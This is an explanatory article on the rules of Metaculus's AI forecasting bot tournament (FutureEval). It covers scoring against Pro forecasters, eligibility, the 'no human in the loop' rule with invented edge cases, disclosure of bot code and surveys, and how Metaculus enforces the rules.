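# Rules of the Metaculus AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament: automation, eligibility and disclosure

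## What is the tournament, and who may enter it?

Metaculus is an online platform where people assign probabilities to questions about world events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Since July 2024 the company, a public benefit corporation, has also run prize tournaments in which only computer programs may forecast. The series was first called the AI Forecasting Benchmark. In February 2026 Metaculus introduced the name FutureEval, which now covers both the tournaments and a leaderboard of ordinary AI models. Metaculus runs these models with a simple prompt on most of its open questions.

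The tournament is meant to measure how close AI forecasting has come to the best human forecasting. When Metaculus opened the first contest, it argued that forecasting is a good way to test AI because the questions require complex reasoning and because nobody yet knows the answers, which makes it hard to train a model specifically for the test.

### What a bot does and how Metaculus scores it

In the tournament, a bot is a program that submits forecasts to Metaculus through its API, the interface that lets outside software exchange data with the site. Most bots use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A bot maker is the person or team that builds and runs a bot.

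Metaculus enters dozens of its own bots as baselines. These Metac Bots share a prompt and differ mainly in the model they use. They illustrate the basic design. The program fetches a question with its background and resolution criteria, then gets a summary of recent news from a search service. It adds all of this to a published Metaculus prompt with instructions to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and finally a probability. The program posts the probability and the reasoning. Outside bot makers often build more complex bots. GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 season, runs several research tools in parallel and aggregates over multiple runs, according to its maker.

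All questions in 2024 were yes-or-no. Wilson and Bash, both of Metaculus, report that the tournament added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. A typical numeric question from 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter.

Metaculus uses spot scoring, which counts only the forecast standing at one set moment. In the first contest, that moment was when the question closed, 24 hours after it opened. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, an analysis of the Spring 2026 survey of bot makers, explains that the "spot peer score" compares a bot's forecast with the geometric mean of its peers' forecasts at that moment. If the peers' mean is 60% and the event happens, a bot that forecast 80% gains points and one that forecast 40% loses them. When all the bots give similar forecasts, their scores change little.

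Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of these scores over the season. Ranking by average would reward a bot that got lucky on a few questions. Metaculus gives the example of a bot named futuresearch, whose average in Spring 2026 was good enough for the top five but which finished 41st because it had forecast on only 51 of 297 questions.

To compare the bots with people, Metaculus pays ten forecasters with strong records, called Pro Forecasters or Pros, to answer some of the same questions (99 of the 297 in Spring 2026). It hides their forecasts from the bots. It then selects the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer and combines their forecasts into a single "bot team" forecast for each question, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It combines the Pros' forecasts in the same way. The two teams get a head-to-head score on each question, where zero means equal accuracy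 and a negative number means the Pros did better. Metaculus also compares the bots with the Community Prediction, which combines the forecasts of the site's users.

### The seasons so far

Metaculus' *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* set out four quarterly contests worth $30,000 each, the first starting on 8 July 2024. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) set out the current plan of four-month seasons worth $50,000, starting in September 2025. MiniBench, a repeating two-week tournament worth $1,000, runs alongside them. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions, and Metaculus recommends it to newcomers as a quick way to test whether a bot works.

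| Season | Prize pool | Entrants | Questions (shared with Pros) | Bot team against Pros, points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | $30,000 | – | 250–500 planned | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | $30,000 | 44 bots | 402 (122) | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | $30,000 | 34 bot makers | 424 (100) | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | $30,000 | – | – (93) | −20.03 |
| Fall 2025 | $50,000 | 164 bots | – | – |
| Spring 2026 | $50,000 | 173 bots | 297 (99) | −1.25 |
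| Summer 2026 | $50,000 | 274 bots | 300–500 planned | −0.26 |
| MiniBench, since September 2025 | about $1,000 a round | – | about 60 a round | – |

The Spring 2026 count of 173 bots includes the Metac Bots; outsiders ran 111. That season's sign-up page, Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, advertised $58,000 for both series, and the extra $8,000 would pay for eight rounds of MiniBench.

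The entry rules matter more now than they did at the start because of the results in the last column. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the Pros ahead of the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. Individual Pros still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

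The first rule on Metaculus's list in both 2024 and 2026 is "no human in the loop", which means a person may not make, adjust or hand-enter a bot's forecast. The rule exists because human help could distort the comparison between bots and professional forecasters. In Q2 2025 the Pros led by 20 points a question, so a few bot makers secretly correcting their bots' forecasts would hardly have changed the result. With a gap of 0.26 points, they could change it. A score near zero could mean that AI had caught up with the Pros, or that people had helped some of the leading bots. One such bot out of ten would barely shift a median, but several might, and even one could take prize money from honest competitors.

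### Two layers of rules

Bots can win prizes in the AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament because its rules admit them. Metaculus's site-wide rules, last modified on 13 June 2025 (Metaculus, 2025), apply to every competition on the site and make bots ineligible for prizes unless a competition's own rules admit them. The tournament's rules override the site-wide rules where the two conflict, and the site-wide rules cover anything the tournament's rules leave out.

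Metaculus lets bots enter the Metaculus Cup, its most popular tournament for people, but pays them nothing there. Bots can win money in the Market Pulse tournaments, worth $7,500 in Summer 2026. Under the general rules, people in the human contests may use AI tools as long as the final forecast reflects their own decision. In the bot tournament, the software may use anything a human forecaster could use, including other people's published forecasts, but the owner may not add their own opinion on a question.

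The remaining general conditions concern people, so for a bot they fall on its maker:

- The minimum age is 13, though single competitions may set other limits.
- Residents of countries under US sanctions, with Russia, Cuba and North Korea as the named examples, may compete and collect rankings and medals, but Metaculus cannot send them money.
- Employees of Metaculus and of its partners may not take part at all, and neither may their immediate family or anyone in their household. For independent contractors the bar applies where their contract contains one.
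- A participant may enter a competition only once. A second entry voids all of that person's entries, and using another email address, identity or device to get round the limit counts as a violation.

In the staff rule, "partners" means a competition's sponsors and any third party that helped arrange it or is "otherwise involved". This could plausibly include the companies that donate model credits to bot makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is unclear whether Metaculus reads the rule that broadly. A tie to a supplier evidently did not bar entry in 2024, a year before the current version of the general rules. That year Metaculus openly introduced Robert Caulk, who had created the template for the news-search service AskNews, as a competitor in the tournament.

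The Metac Bots are ranked on the leaderboard but receive no prize money. In Q2 2025, one of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, finished second, so Metaculus gave the top three prizes to the three best outside bots.

Before paying a prize, Metaculus can ask the winner for proof of identity or eligibility, a US tax form (there is a version for foreigners) and bank details. A winner who doesn't supply them within the time allowed, which is at most 180 days, forfeits the prize. Since 2026, a bot maker must also have filled in Metaculus's survey about the bot.

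Entrants can join after the tournament has started. A newcomer to the Summer 2026 season started with zero points, which put the bot in the middle of the leaderboard because scores can be positive or negative. Entry costs little, since the donated credits cover the models and AskNews supplies searches.

### Setting up an account

In 2024 each bot needed its own account, separate from its maker's. The maker clicked "Create a Bot Account" on the tournament's page, chose a name and password, and gave an email address for the bot. For makers with only one address, Metaculus suggested adding "+bot" before the @ sign, which Gmail allows. The site treats the result as a new address, but the mail still arrives in the same inbox. After clicking the link in the confirmation email, the maker was logged in as the bot and could get the access token that the program uses to identify itself.

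Only bot accounts could forecast in the tournament, so a person with one human account and one bot account still had a single entry. Holding both was not a way to enter more than once using multiple addresses, which the general rules now forbid.

By 2026 the order had changed. Metaculus now says that a person signs up as an ordinary user, then creates a bot on the settings page and copies its token. The bot therefore belongs to a user from the start, whereas in 2024 it had its own separate registration, and a similar email address might be the only sign of who owned it.

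### How many bots may one person enter?

The Q3 2024 rules allowed "Only 1 bot per person or team" and required users who were working together to submit one bot between them. The Spring 2026 rules instead allow "One prize-eligible bot per user".

Read literally, the newer wording limits prizes but not the number of entries. A user could then run several bots in the same season, with one competing for money and the rest only for rank. This would help bot makers, who, as Metaculus notes, often lack the means to test two versions of a bot against each other. Entering both would let them compare the versions on several hundred questions. The general rule against entering twice doesn't prevent this if the tournament's own rule overrides it, but it would still apply to a person who opened a second user account to get a second prize-eligible bot.

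The other change is from "person or team" to "user", and its effect is less clear. In 2024, two colleagues who built bots together could enter only one. Read literally, the 2026 line allows them one prize-eligible bot each if they have separate Metaculus accounts. But that line comes from a list of five "basic rules", and the full rules are on a separate resources page, so the lack of a team clause in the list is no evidence that Metaculus dropped it.

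The change came between the Q3 2024 contest and the Spring 2026 season, which Metaculus announced on 17 December 2025, but the exact date is unclear. A reasonable guess is the summer of 2025, when Metaculus replaced the quarterly contests with the present seasons and, on 30 July, first posted the resources page.

### Teams and prize money

The general rules forbid several people from competing under one account unless a competition allows it. The bot tournament allowed it from its first season. Under the Q3 2024 rules, Metaculus pays a team's winnings either to an entity representing the group, such as a company, or in equal shares to the members. A team that wants to split the money unequally therefore has to form an entity or redistribute the money privately afterwards.

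In Q2 2025 the winner, Panshul42, received $7,550, about a quarter of the prize pool. Second and third place received $4,563 and $3,270, and 16 other bots shared $14,617. Because the pool is fixed, each additional paid bot leaves less for the others, so competitors have an interest in how strictly Metaculus applies the one-bot limit.

### The two Preseen bots

The tournament seems to have applied the newer wording in Spring 2026, when Preseen-Atlas finished second and Preseen-Chestnut fifth. Their average scores were almost identical, at 18.25 and 18.26 points per question. Atlas placed higher because it answered more questions, about 290 compared with 228, based on dividing each bot's total score by its average.

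Preseen builds AI forecasting agents. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026), an announcement by an investor in the company, names its two founders as Venia Veselovsky and Theo Summer, and adds that Summer had won the Fall 2025 tournament with his own bot before leaving his software job. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* provides outside evidence linking Chestnut to Preseen, since it mentions the bot by name while discussing the company's results in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who works with the company, also describes its Cup entry in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), but not its bots in the FutureEval season. The evidence linking Atlas to Preseen is the shared name, which is enough to identify the company but does not show which user registered the bot.

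How the rule applies depends on who registered the bots. If one user owned both, the Spring 2026 wording lets both compete, but only one can win money. If each founder registered one, both could be eligible for prizes under that wording, though the 2024 clause on people working together would have allowed them only one bot. The results show no sign of a breach.

It is also unclear whether Preseen received one prize or two. For Q2 2025 Metaculus named the top three winners with their amounts, but its analysis of Spring 2026 gives scores without payments. The closest evidence is the survey analysis, which counts 30 participants who won prize money and nine who had a bot in the top ten. The count of nine is equally consistent with one maker owning two of the top ten bots and with one maker not answering the survey.

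## What does "no human in the loop" forbid and allow?

Metaculus lets a bot's maker pick the model, write the prompt, choose a news service and decide how to combine several runs. It does not let a person's judgment about a particular question affect the bot's forecast on that question.

Metaculus published its most detailed version of the rule for the Q3 2024 contest, in a list of highlights from the official rules. Four clauses stand under "No human in the loop":

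- A bot may use any resource generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on Metaculus or other platforms.
- The owner's personal forecast on a specific question may not influence the bot's forecast in any way.
- A maker may not preview how the bot forecasts on open or upcoming questions and then update the bot because of what the preview showed.
- A person may not copy and paste forecasts into the tournament. A person may start the bot by hand every day, but the bot itself must forecast and comment through the API.

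### Starting the bot by hand

The ban on copying applies even if the person pastes in exactly what the bot produced. Metaculus gives no reason, but a likely one is that it could not tell an exact copy from an altered one. When a person only starts the program, the software submits the forecast directly to the site.

The bot's maker still controls how often the program runs. Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so the maker could rerun the bot until it produced a number close to their own view. The 2024 text does not mention reruns, but choosing a result this way would let the maker's forecast influence the bot's, which the rules forbid. A bot that always runs five times and takes the median avoids this problem.

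In the first contest, one manual run a day could cover every question, because between five and ten questions opened at 10:30 each morning, Eastern time, and stayed open for 24 hours. In Q4 2024 Metaculus still told users of its basic template to add scheduling or run the bot by hand each weekday. By Q2 2025 Metaculus was releasing about 50 questions a week, one every two hours, day and night, and closing each one before the next opened. A maker who started the bot once a day could answer at most seven of the week's 50 questions. Since the ranking adds up scores over all questions, the permission to run a bot by hand had become almost useless to anyone hoping to win.

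### Why previewing counts as human involvement

Metaculus describes updating a bot to do well on open or upcoming questions as "effectively having a human in the loop", because the maker can use the updates to steer the bot's forecasts. Suppose a question asks whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month. The bot gives 40% in a private test, but its maker believes the right answer is about 70%. The maker rewrites the prompt to put more weight on recent speeches and gets 55%, then rewrites it again, gets 70%, and lets the bot run in the tournament. The 70% is the maker's own forecast, even though the maker never typed a number and the forecast arrived through the API as required.

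That description makes most sense if it concerns only particular questions the maker has looked at. Taken literally, it would cover nearly every improvement, since nearly all are meant to help a bot on upcoming questions, yet the same list of rules encourages makers to improve their bots.

Metaculus bans previewing a forecast and then making an update, but it also advises makers not to test on open or upcoming tournament questions at all. A maker who looks at a preview and changes nothing has followed the rule but not the advice. A maker might also preview a forecast, decide it looks foolish and switch the bot off for that question, because skipping it scores zero and the maker expects the forecast to lose points. It is unclear whether switching the bot off counts as an "update", though the decision depends on a person's view of one question.

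Software can skip questions without raising this issue. One Q2 2025 entrant told Metaculus that the bot withheld every yes-or-no forecast above 50%, because it had done badly on such forecasts the quarter before. The filter applied to a whole class of questions and needed no human decision on any of them. (The entrant later thought it had been a mistake, because bots that answered those questions correctly pulled ahead.)

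It is also unclear which questions count as "open". The advice refers to tournament questions, but the ban is not limited to them. This matters because Metaculus took some tournament questions from its main site, so a question a maker used for testing there could later appear in the tournament. Five of the 19 prize winners who answered the Q2 2025 survey had tested their bots against the Community Prediction, which usually means treating it as the true probability and calculating the bot's expected score. A maker can do this before a question resolves, so it is tempting to use questions that are still open.

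### Why testing on closed questions is allowed

Nobody can change a bot's forecast after the question closes. The maker can only use what they learn from it on other questions, for example that the bot misreads deadlines or relies on old news. In the first contest, closed questions could take until early October to resolve, so makers often had to judge the bot's reasoning before they knew the outcome.

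Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses, reports that 66% of Fall 2025 prize winners manually reviewed their bots' output. In the Q2 2025 survey, makers who did substantial manual review scored 1,041 points more on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −223 to 2,305, so there may have been no benefit.

Closed questions can also resemble open ones. In 2024 Metaculus asked about the net favorability of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on 1 September and again on 1 October. A maker who adjusted the prompt after studying the bot's September forecast was also preparing the bot for October. Such overlap was common. In its analysis that September, Metaculus reduced the weight of about 60% of the questions because they repeated or resembled others. The rules still allow makers to learn from closed questions. A ban would have left them with almost nothing relevant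 to test on.

### Updating the bot and updating a forecast

Metaculus encourages bot makers to change their bots during a season if they have a better idea. Panshul42, the Q2 2025 winner, switched to a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. Another team realized a few days into that season that its bot should read the web pages linked in the questions. Metaculus kept its own Metac Bots unchanged throughout the quarter.

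In the main tournament, a bot may revise a forecast it has already submitted, but it doesn't have to. Metaculus's ordinary peer score averages performance over a question's whole lifetime, so an outdated forecast lowers the score until the forecaster replaces it. The tournament instead uses spot scoring, which counts only the forecast in place when the question closes. If a question closes at 2:00 and the bot posts 30% at 12:05 and 60% at 1:30, only the 60% counts. If the bot never updates its first forecast, the 30% counts, with no penalty.

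In Q2 2025, Metaculus took the spot score when a question closed, as it had in the first contest, although questions now closed after two hours. In the Spring and Summer 2026 announcements, Metaculus does not specify when it takes the score, but it tells bot makers that their bots need not update their forecasts. The timing could matter for a bot that does update, because on its main site Metaculus often takes the spot score when it reveals the Community Prediction, and a later revision would not count toward that score.

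Unlike the main tournament, the Market Pulse tournaments require bots to handle groups of numeric questions and keep updating their forecasts while the questions are open, according to Metaculus (2026). A bot that forecasts once and stops would be a complete entry in the main tournament but a poor one in Market Pulse.

### Using other people's forecasts

Metaculus lets bots use public forecasts, including those on its own site, but hides the Community Prediction on open tournament questions. Human forecasters can look up a betting market or a related Metaculus question, so for a fair comparison, bots should be able to do the same. But if bots could see the Community Prediction on the question they were forecasting, they could copy it.

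Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, the announcement of the Q4 2024 winners, reports that the Community Prediction would have finished second in that contest. A program that only copied it could have won a large prize, and the benchmark would then have measured the skill of Metaculus's users.

Metaculus prevented this mainly through the way it ran the questions. When it used questions from the Quarterly Cup, a contest for people, it gave them to the bots before revealing the Community Prediction. It also favored questions that did not appear elsewhere, to reward independent reasoning. Repeated questions were harder to protect, since everyone could see the forecasts from the first time. Metaculus proposed giving these questions lower weights, one half the second time it asked a question, one third the third time, and so on. A bot could still copy the old forecasts but would gain less by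 doing so. Metaculus also justified the lower weights by pointing to the overlap between the questions themselves.

Metaculus planned to import most questions for the Spring 2026 tournament from its regular feed so that it could compare bots with the Community Prediction, according to *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. Many tournament questions would then also appear on the main site, which makes it more important that the bots finish before the Community Prediction appears there.

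Seven of the 19 winners surveyed in Q2 2025 had bots that checked forecasts on similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets. The maker of TomL2bot, which finished eighth, tried looking up similar Metaculus questions and found it did not help. That is only one maker's experience, but a similar question may have a different deadline or different criteria, so a forecast on it is less useful than a forecast on the same question.

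### Four invented cases

The following cases are invented, and none describes a real entrant. They apply the Q3 2024 text.

**Fixing a crash mid-season.** If a bot crashes whenever a multiple-choice question has more than eight options, its maker may repair the code, since the rules allow updates and a crash produces no forecast for the maker to react to. The maker can probably also run the repaired bot on the question that caused the crash. In Q2 2025, many bots, including Metac Bots, had the same fault in their multiple-choice code, and Metaculus relaunched the eight affected questions, which gave makers a second chance at questions they could already have seen.

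The answer is less clear when the fault shows up only in the forecast. One Q2 2025 team said its biggest loss came from confusing units of millions on a numeric question. A maker who spots and corrects such an error while the question is open has changed the bot because of a forecast they saw on an open question. The wording of the ban covers this, even though the maker added no opinion about the outcome. The text has no exception for bugs, so the safe course is to wait until the question closes.

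**Rewriting a prompt after reading a forecast on an open question.** Suppose a bot gives an 85% chance of a ceasefire by June. Its maker finds this too confident, adds a general warning against overconfidence to the prompt and runs the bot again. The rules forbid this, even though the warning doesn't mention the ceasefire. Metaculus's explanation of the ban covers any update meant to improve the result on an open question, so the ban applies even if reading a forecast already on the site isn't a "preview".

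The maker could instead wait until the ceasefire question has closed before using the new prompt. The original 85% would then stand, which removes most of the harm. But the ban has no time limit, and the new prompt might still affect other open questions about the same war. The text is unclear on whether this is acceptable.

**Adding a general rule about base rates.** A maker tells the bot to begin every forecast by working out how often similar events have happened. The rules allow this if the idea did not come from previewing an open question. Starting from base rates is ordinary forecasting practice, and the Metac Bots' prompt contains a similar instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. In the Fall 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of winners.

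Metaculus provides no test for when such a rule is general enough. "Governing parties usually lose seats in midterm elections" is a generalization from history, but if the tournament has only one open question about a midterm election, adding that sentence comes close to giving the bot an answer.

A bot maker expects a certain candidate to become governor and writes code that returns 80% whenever a question names that race. If the tournament has such a question, this clearly breaks the rule, because the 80% is the maker's personal forecast even though software submits it.

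Suppose instead that the maker wrote the code before any question about the race existed. The forecast might be allowed under the wording of the rule, because there was no "specific question" for the maker to have a forecast on. It is much harder to justify given the contest's stated purpose, since Metaculus wants to measure the accuracy of bots and this forecast would reflect only the maker's judgment. The rules allow a bot to find a published election model by itself and adopt its 80%. If the maker copies the same figure into the code by hand, the case is borderline, because the forecast is public but a person selected it for one race.

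### Testing under the 2026 rules

Metaculus has given bot makers somewhere to practice from the start. In 2024 it offered a warm-up series and a demonstration page for trying out prompts. For Spring 2026 it suggested practice questions and the MiniBench round that began on 22 December. For Summer 2026 it added a permanent testing area with one question of every type, including types the tournament does not use. Makers can use this area to check whether a bot crashes, but it has too few questions to show whether the bot forecasts well.

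MiniBench is more useful for that, and 54% of participants in a Metaculus survey found it valuable for refining their bots. Its questions belong to a separate contest, so testing there does not normally preview the main tournament. But MiniBench also pays prizes, and the Spring 2026 sign-up page lists the same basic rules for both series. A maker can clearly change the bot between rounds, but reading its forecast on an open MiniBench question, editing the prompt and rerunning the bot on that question would seem to break the preview ban, if the 2024 version of the ban applies to MiniBench.

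Whether it does is uncertain. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* only summarizes the basic rules, and the summary keeps the phrase "No human in the loop" but omits the clauses that explained it in 2024. In its two 2026 season announcements, Metaculus neither withdraws the preview ban nor recommends testing on open questions in the main tournament. In both, it invites newcomers to enter an early version of a bot and improve it during the season, which the 2024 rules also allowed.

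## What must bot makers disclose?

Metaculus requires each bot to explain its forecasts in comments. It also asks bot makers for either the code or a description of the bot, and sends them a questionnaire after the season. Makers do not have to publish their code.

### Rationale comments

In the first contest, a forecast counted only if the bot also posted its reasoning as a comment on the question. Metaculus had bots post these comments as private notes and made them public once the question closed. The delay presumably stopped bots that forecast late in the day from copying earlier ones.

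Metaculus did not score the comments, and the published highlights of the 2024 rules set no minimum length or standard of quality. But comments can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the score. In Q4 2024, one question asked whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The bot pgodzinai gave this 3%, while the median Pro gave it 72%. Metaculus found from the bot's comments that it had put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when the real figure was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot beat the Pros by 124 points on that question despite its error.

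Comments are a less reliable guide to how a bot arrived at its number. Entropic Thoughts' *The Making of a Forecasting Bot* describes the Basean Loom, a bot whose maker planned to enter it in the Q4 2024 contest. Asked whether anyone in Sweden would die from fireworks on New Year's Eve, the bot combined several estimates from a language model and got 4.9%. A formula that pulls extreme forecasts toward the middle then raised this to 18%. The Loom's summary lists that step, but a comment containing only the model's text would omit it. Similarly, the Metac Bots run their prompt five times and submit a combination of the five answers, so no single line of reasoning produces the final number.

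The short list of rules for Spring 2026 still requires a comment with each forecast. It does not mention private notes or specify whether a forecast without a comment counts. The notes probably stayed private until closing, since Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts from the Pros that season and public comments would have revealed them.

### Code or a description

To claim prize money in 2024, a winner had to give Metaculus either the bot's code or a description of how it worked, including any significant changes made during the contest. Metaculus reminded the Q4 2024 winners to have their descriptions ready.

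The clause about changes matters because a bot's total score may combine forecasts from quite different programs. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* collects anonymous survey answers from Spring 2026. One maker reports switching to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the season and blames the new model for a worse result. Another stopped applying a mathematical correction to the bot's forecasts at about the halfway point. A description of either bot as it stood at the end of the season would be wrong about how it made roughly half of its forecasts.

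By Spring 2026, the rule applied to "bot makers", not only prize winners. They must be willing to share their code or a description, and must let Metaculus staff inspect the code. The word "willing" suggests that Metaculus does not collect a description from everyone.

Makers have to disclose somewhat more if they want free credits, but not if they pay for everything themselves. In 2024, those who wanted credits had to describe their current or planned bot and estimate how much text it would process. For Spring 2026, Metaculus asked returning makers to describe their bots again because designs change so much between seasons. AskNews asks for the maker's full name, employer or other affiliation, and a LinkedIn or similar profile.

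### Private code and the confidentiality clause

Metaculus said in 2024 that it did not want to force entrants to disclose their prompts and architecture, "in order to encourage private IP participation" (IP is intellectual property, such as a method that a company hopes to sell). It intended the comments and descriptions to give the public some insight without discouraging entrants who wanted to keep their methods private.

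Such companies did enter. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) names Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch as startups that build specialized forecasting AI, and bots with Mantic or Preseen in their names took three of the top five places in Spring 2026. Hobbyists also keep their code private. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that seven of the top ten bot makers that season were hobbyists, yet none of the top ten bots was open source.

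The hobbyist who made the Basean Loom gave three reasons for not releasing its full code. Mainly, he thought the code was badly written and did not want his name on it. He also wanted to see how the bot compared with other approaches rather than with improved versions of itself, and the code still contained his access keys for paid services.

The site-wide rules give little protection to a maker who submits private material. Metaculus says it has "no obligation to hold a Competition Entry in confidence", and it defines an entry as any user content that it considers to pertain to a competition. That definition is broad enough to include a description of a bot or a copy of its code. Metaculus may also pass its rights in an entry to a competition's sponsors and other partners, as far as its terms of use permit.

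The tournament's own published rules don't seem to override this. Metaculus said it would not force makers to publish their methods, but it did not promise to keep secret whatever they chose to send. A company with valuable code was therefore safer sending a general description, at least in 2024. The inspection rule makes it harder to share only a description, although code that an employee only looks at may not count as user content.

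Metaculus has been more careful than its rules require. It got permission from pgodzinai's maker before describing his method, and it lists survey respondents' code repositories only if they agree. Metaculus gives no written guarantee of this care, so a company deciding whether to enter would be relying on its record.

### The bot survey

Metaculus at first surveyed only winners. In Q4 2024 it sent the survey to the makers of bots with positive scores, and 13 replied. In December 2025, when it announced the Spring 2026 season, it extended the survey to everyone who had taken part in Fall 2025 and said that anyone who didn't answer would be ineligible for Spring prizes. In May 2026 Metaculus repeated that both winners and non-winners "are required to fill in a survey about their bot".

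Four months later, in its analysis of the Spring season, Metaculus described the survey as "required for prize winners, and optional for non-winners".

Both statements could be true, judging by the May announcement. The only penalty it mentions is the loss of prizes. In its example, a maker who competed in Fall 2025 has to complete both the Fall and Spring surveys to be eligible for Spring 2026 prizes. The Spring survey is therefore optional in the sense that someone who won nothing in Spring can skip it and lose nothing that season. But if the same pattern holds, they could not collect a prize in Summer. Metaculus may instead have relaxed the rule between May and September. Either way, a maker who hopes to win money later has good reason to answer. Those who never received an earlier survey can write to Metaculus, which suggests that missing one does not always rule out a prize.

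Many non-winners apparently treated the survey as optional. For Fall 2025, Metaculus received answers from 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes, so any comparison between winners and non-winners that season rests on only ten non-winners. For Spring 2026, it received 58 responses. Ten came from people who had entered only MiniBench, which leaves 48 for the main tournament, where outsiders ran 111 bots.

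*What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* lists the Spring 2026 questions. They cover the models that produced the final forecast and those in supporting roles, the sources of research, the number of model calls and the cost per question, the hours spent on development, and the size of the team. They also cover how many versions of the bot forecast live during the season.

Metaculus matches the answers to the leaderboard but publishes the results mainly as totals and correlations. Of the 33 features it tested for Spring 2026, none had a statistically significant link to performance after correction for the number of tests. Among Fall 2025 winners, Metaculus had found that bots which capped their forecasts at a maximum and minimum did better, with a correlation of 0.48, but in Spring the correlation was −0.03. The Spring figure included non-winners, so the two are not strictly comparable.

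Metaculus also published advice from 37 bot makers to other makers, word for word but without names and in random order. It included their accounts of approaches they had abandoned only with their permission. The anonymity is imperfect because one maker mentions finishing 20th in Fall and about 63rd in Spring, which readers can check against the public leaderboards.

### What outsiders learned about three bots

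Metaculus's most detailed description of a private bot is probably its account of pgodzinai, which won the Q4 2024 contest and, according to Metaculus, earned its maker, software engineer Phil Godzin, $9,500. Godzin agreed to let Metaculus explain how the bot worked. It first grouped related questions and forecast them together, so that, for example, the chance of Biden signing more than four executive orders could not exceed the chance of his signing more than three. It collected news from Perplexity and AskNews. It then ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, discarded the two most extreme answers and averaged the other six.

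A competent programmer could build a similar bot from this description but not an identical one, because the prompts ran to several paragraphs and Metaculus only summarized them. When a reader asked whether the code or prompts were public, Metaculus replied that the code was not and pointed to its own template bot. Godzin suspected that grouping the questions explained much of his success, but without the code, outsiders can't test this by removing that step and checking whether the bot's scores fall.

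Less is known about GreeneiBot2, the Spring 2026 winner. It is not open source, but its maker supplied a public overview. According to Metaculus's summary of that overview, the bot searches with AskNews, Perplexity and GPT-5, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and checks that its forecasts meet the platform's requirements before submitting them. The summary omits which models make the final forecast, how many times they run, and how the bot weighs their answers. Metaculus says it is relaying the maker's account and does not claim that any part of it caused the bot's performance.

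Anyone can read the code for nostreambot, which finished 11th that season. Its maker, Jan Flatley-Feldman, published it under the MIT license, which lets others copy, change and sell it, and also wrote a retrospective on how the parts fit together. The bot asks several leading models for a forecast and normally takes the median. One of them is Grok, included because its errors tend to differ from those of the others. Anyone who doubts this could replace Grok with another model and measure the difference on new questions, which is not possible with either of the two winners.

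### Should the best bots have to be public?

Stanford University's AI measurement group, AIMS, chose the opposite rule for *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed on 30 November 2026. Entrants submit programs that predict whether a given AI system answered a benchmark question correctly. The top ten teams must publish their code under the MIT license or the similar Apache 2.0 license to appear in the final ranking. Entrants are also asked to disclose outside data and any use of AI coding assistants.

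This suits Stanford's contest better than Metaculus's. The Stanford organizers run every program themselves on recorded answers they have never released, so they already hold the code and can run it again later. A Metaculus bot runs on its maker's own system and forecasts events that have not happened yet. If rerun afterward, the bot may find the outcomes in the news. One Spring 2026 entrant warned that this makes tests on resolved questions look "far better than live". Published code would let others inspect a winning bot and try it on future questions, but not repeat the season under the original conditions.

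Requiring bot makers to publish their code could also drive away some of the tournament's best entrants. At least eight of the ten bots on the Spring 2026 team that faced the Pros were not open source. Some of their makers would surely publish rather than give up a prize, but a startup that sells forecasts might leave. If the strongest bots left, Metaculus would no longer be comparing the best AI with the best people, and it needs only the forecasts and outcomes to make that comparison.

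Secrecy is making it harder to find out why the best bots are good. In early 2025 the code behind nearly the best performance was public, because Metaculus's own simple bots finished first in Q1 and second in Q2. In Spring 2026 the best of them finished 18th. Metaculus attributes the shift to better scaffolding, the software that makers build around a model, which the top ten keep private.

A contest can also encourage both accuracy and reproducibility. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, asks teams to forecast the results of social science experiments and offers $500,000 across two divisions. The open division allows any kind of model, to find out how accurate forecasts can get, and the other is for reproducible methods. Metaculus could similarly set aside part of its $50,000 for the best bots with public code. Companies could still compete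 for the rest while keeping their methods private, and hobbyists would have a reason to tidy up and release their code.

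## How does Metaculus check that the rules are followed?

Metaculus can't see how a bot produces its forecasts, because the bot runs on its maker's system and sends only the forecast and the comment to the site. Metaculus relies mainly on short question windows, which make it hard to forecast by hand, and on checks of the winners before it pays them.

### Short question windows

In the first contest, questions stayed open for 24 hours, which gave a person enough time to forecast by hand. For Q1 2025 Metaculus switched to random opening times to "reinforce the principle" of no human in the loop. Some questions would stay open for only one or two hours, and up to ten could open at once. If ten questions were open for the same hour, a person forecasting by hand would have about six minutes for each.

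Metaculus also began to retire its Google Colab template, a notebook that bot makers had to start manually, and directed them to a template that could run on a schedule. Until scored questions began on 20 January, Metaculus opened a short-lived, unscored question every hour so that makers could prepare their bots for the new format.

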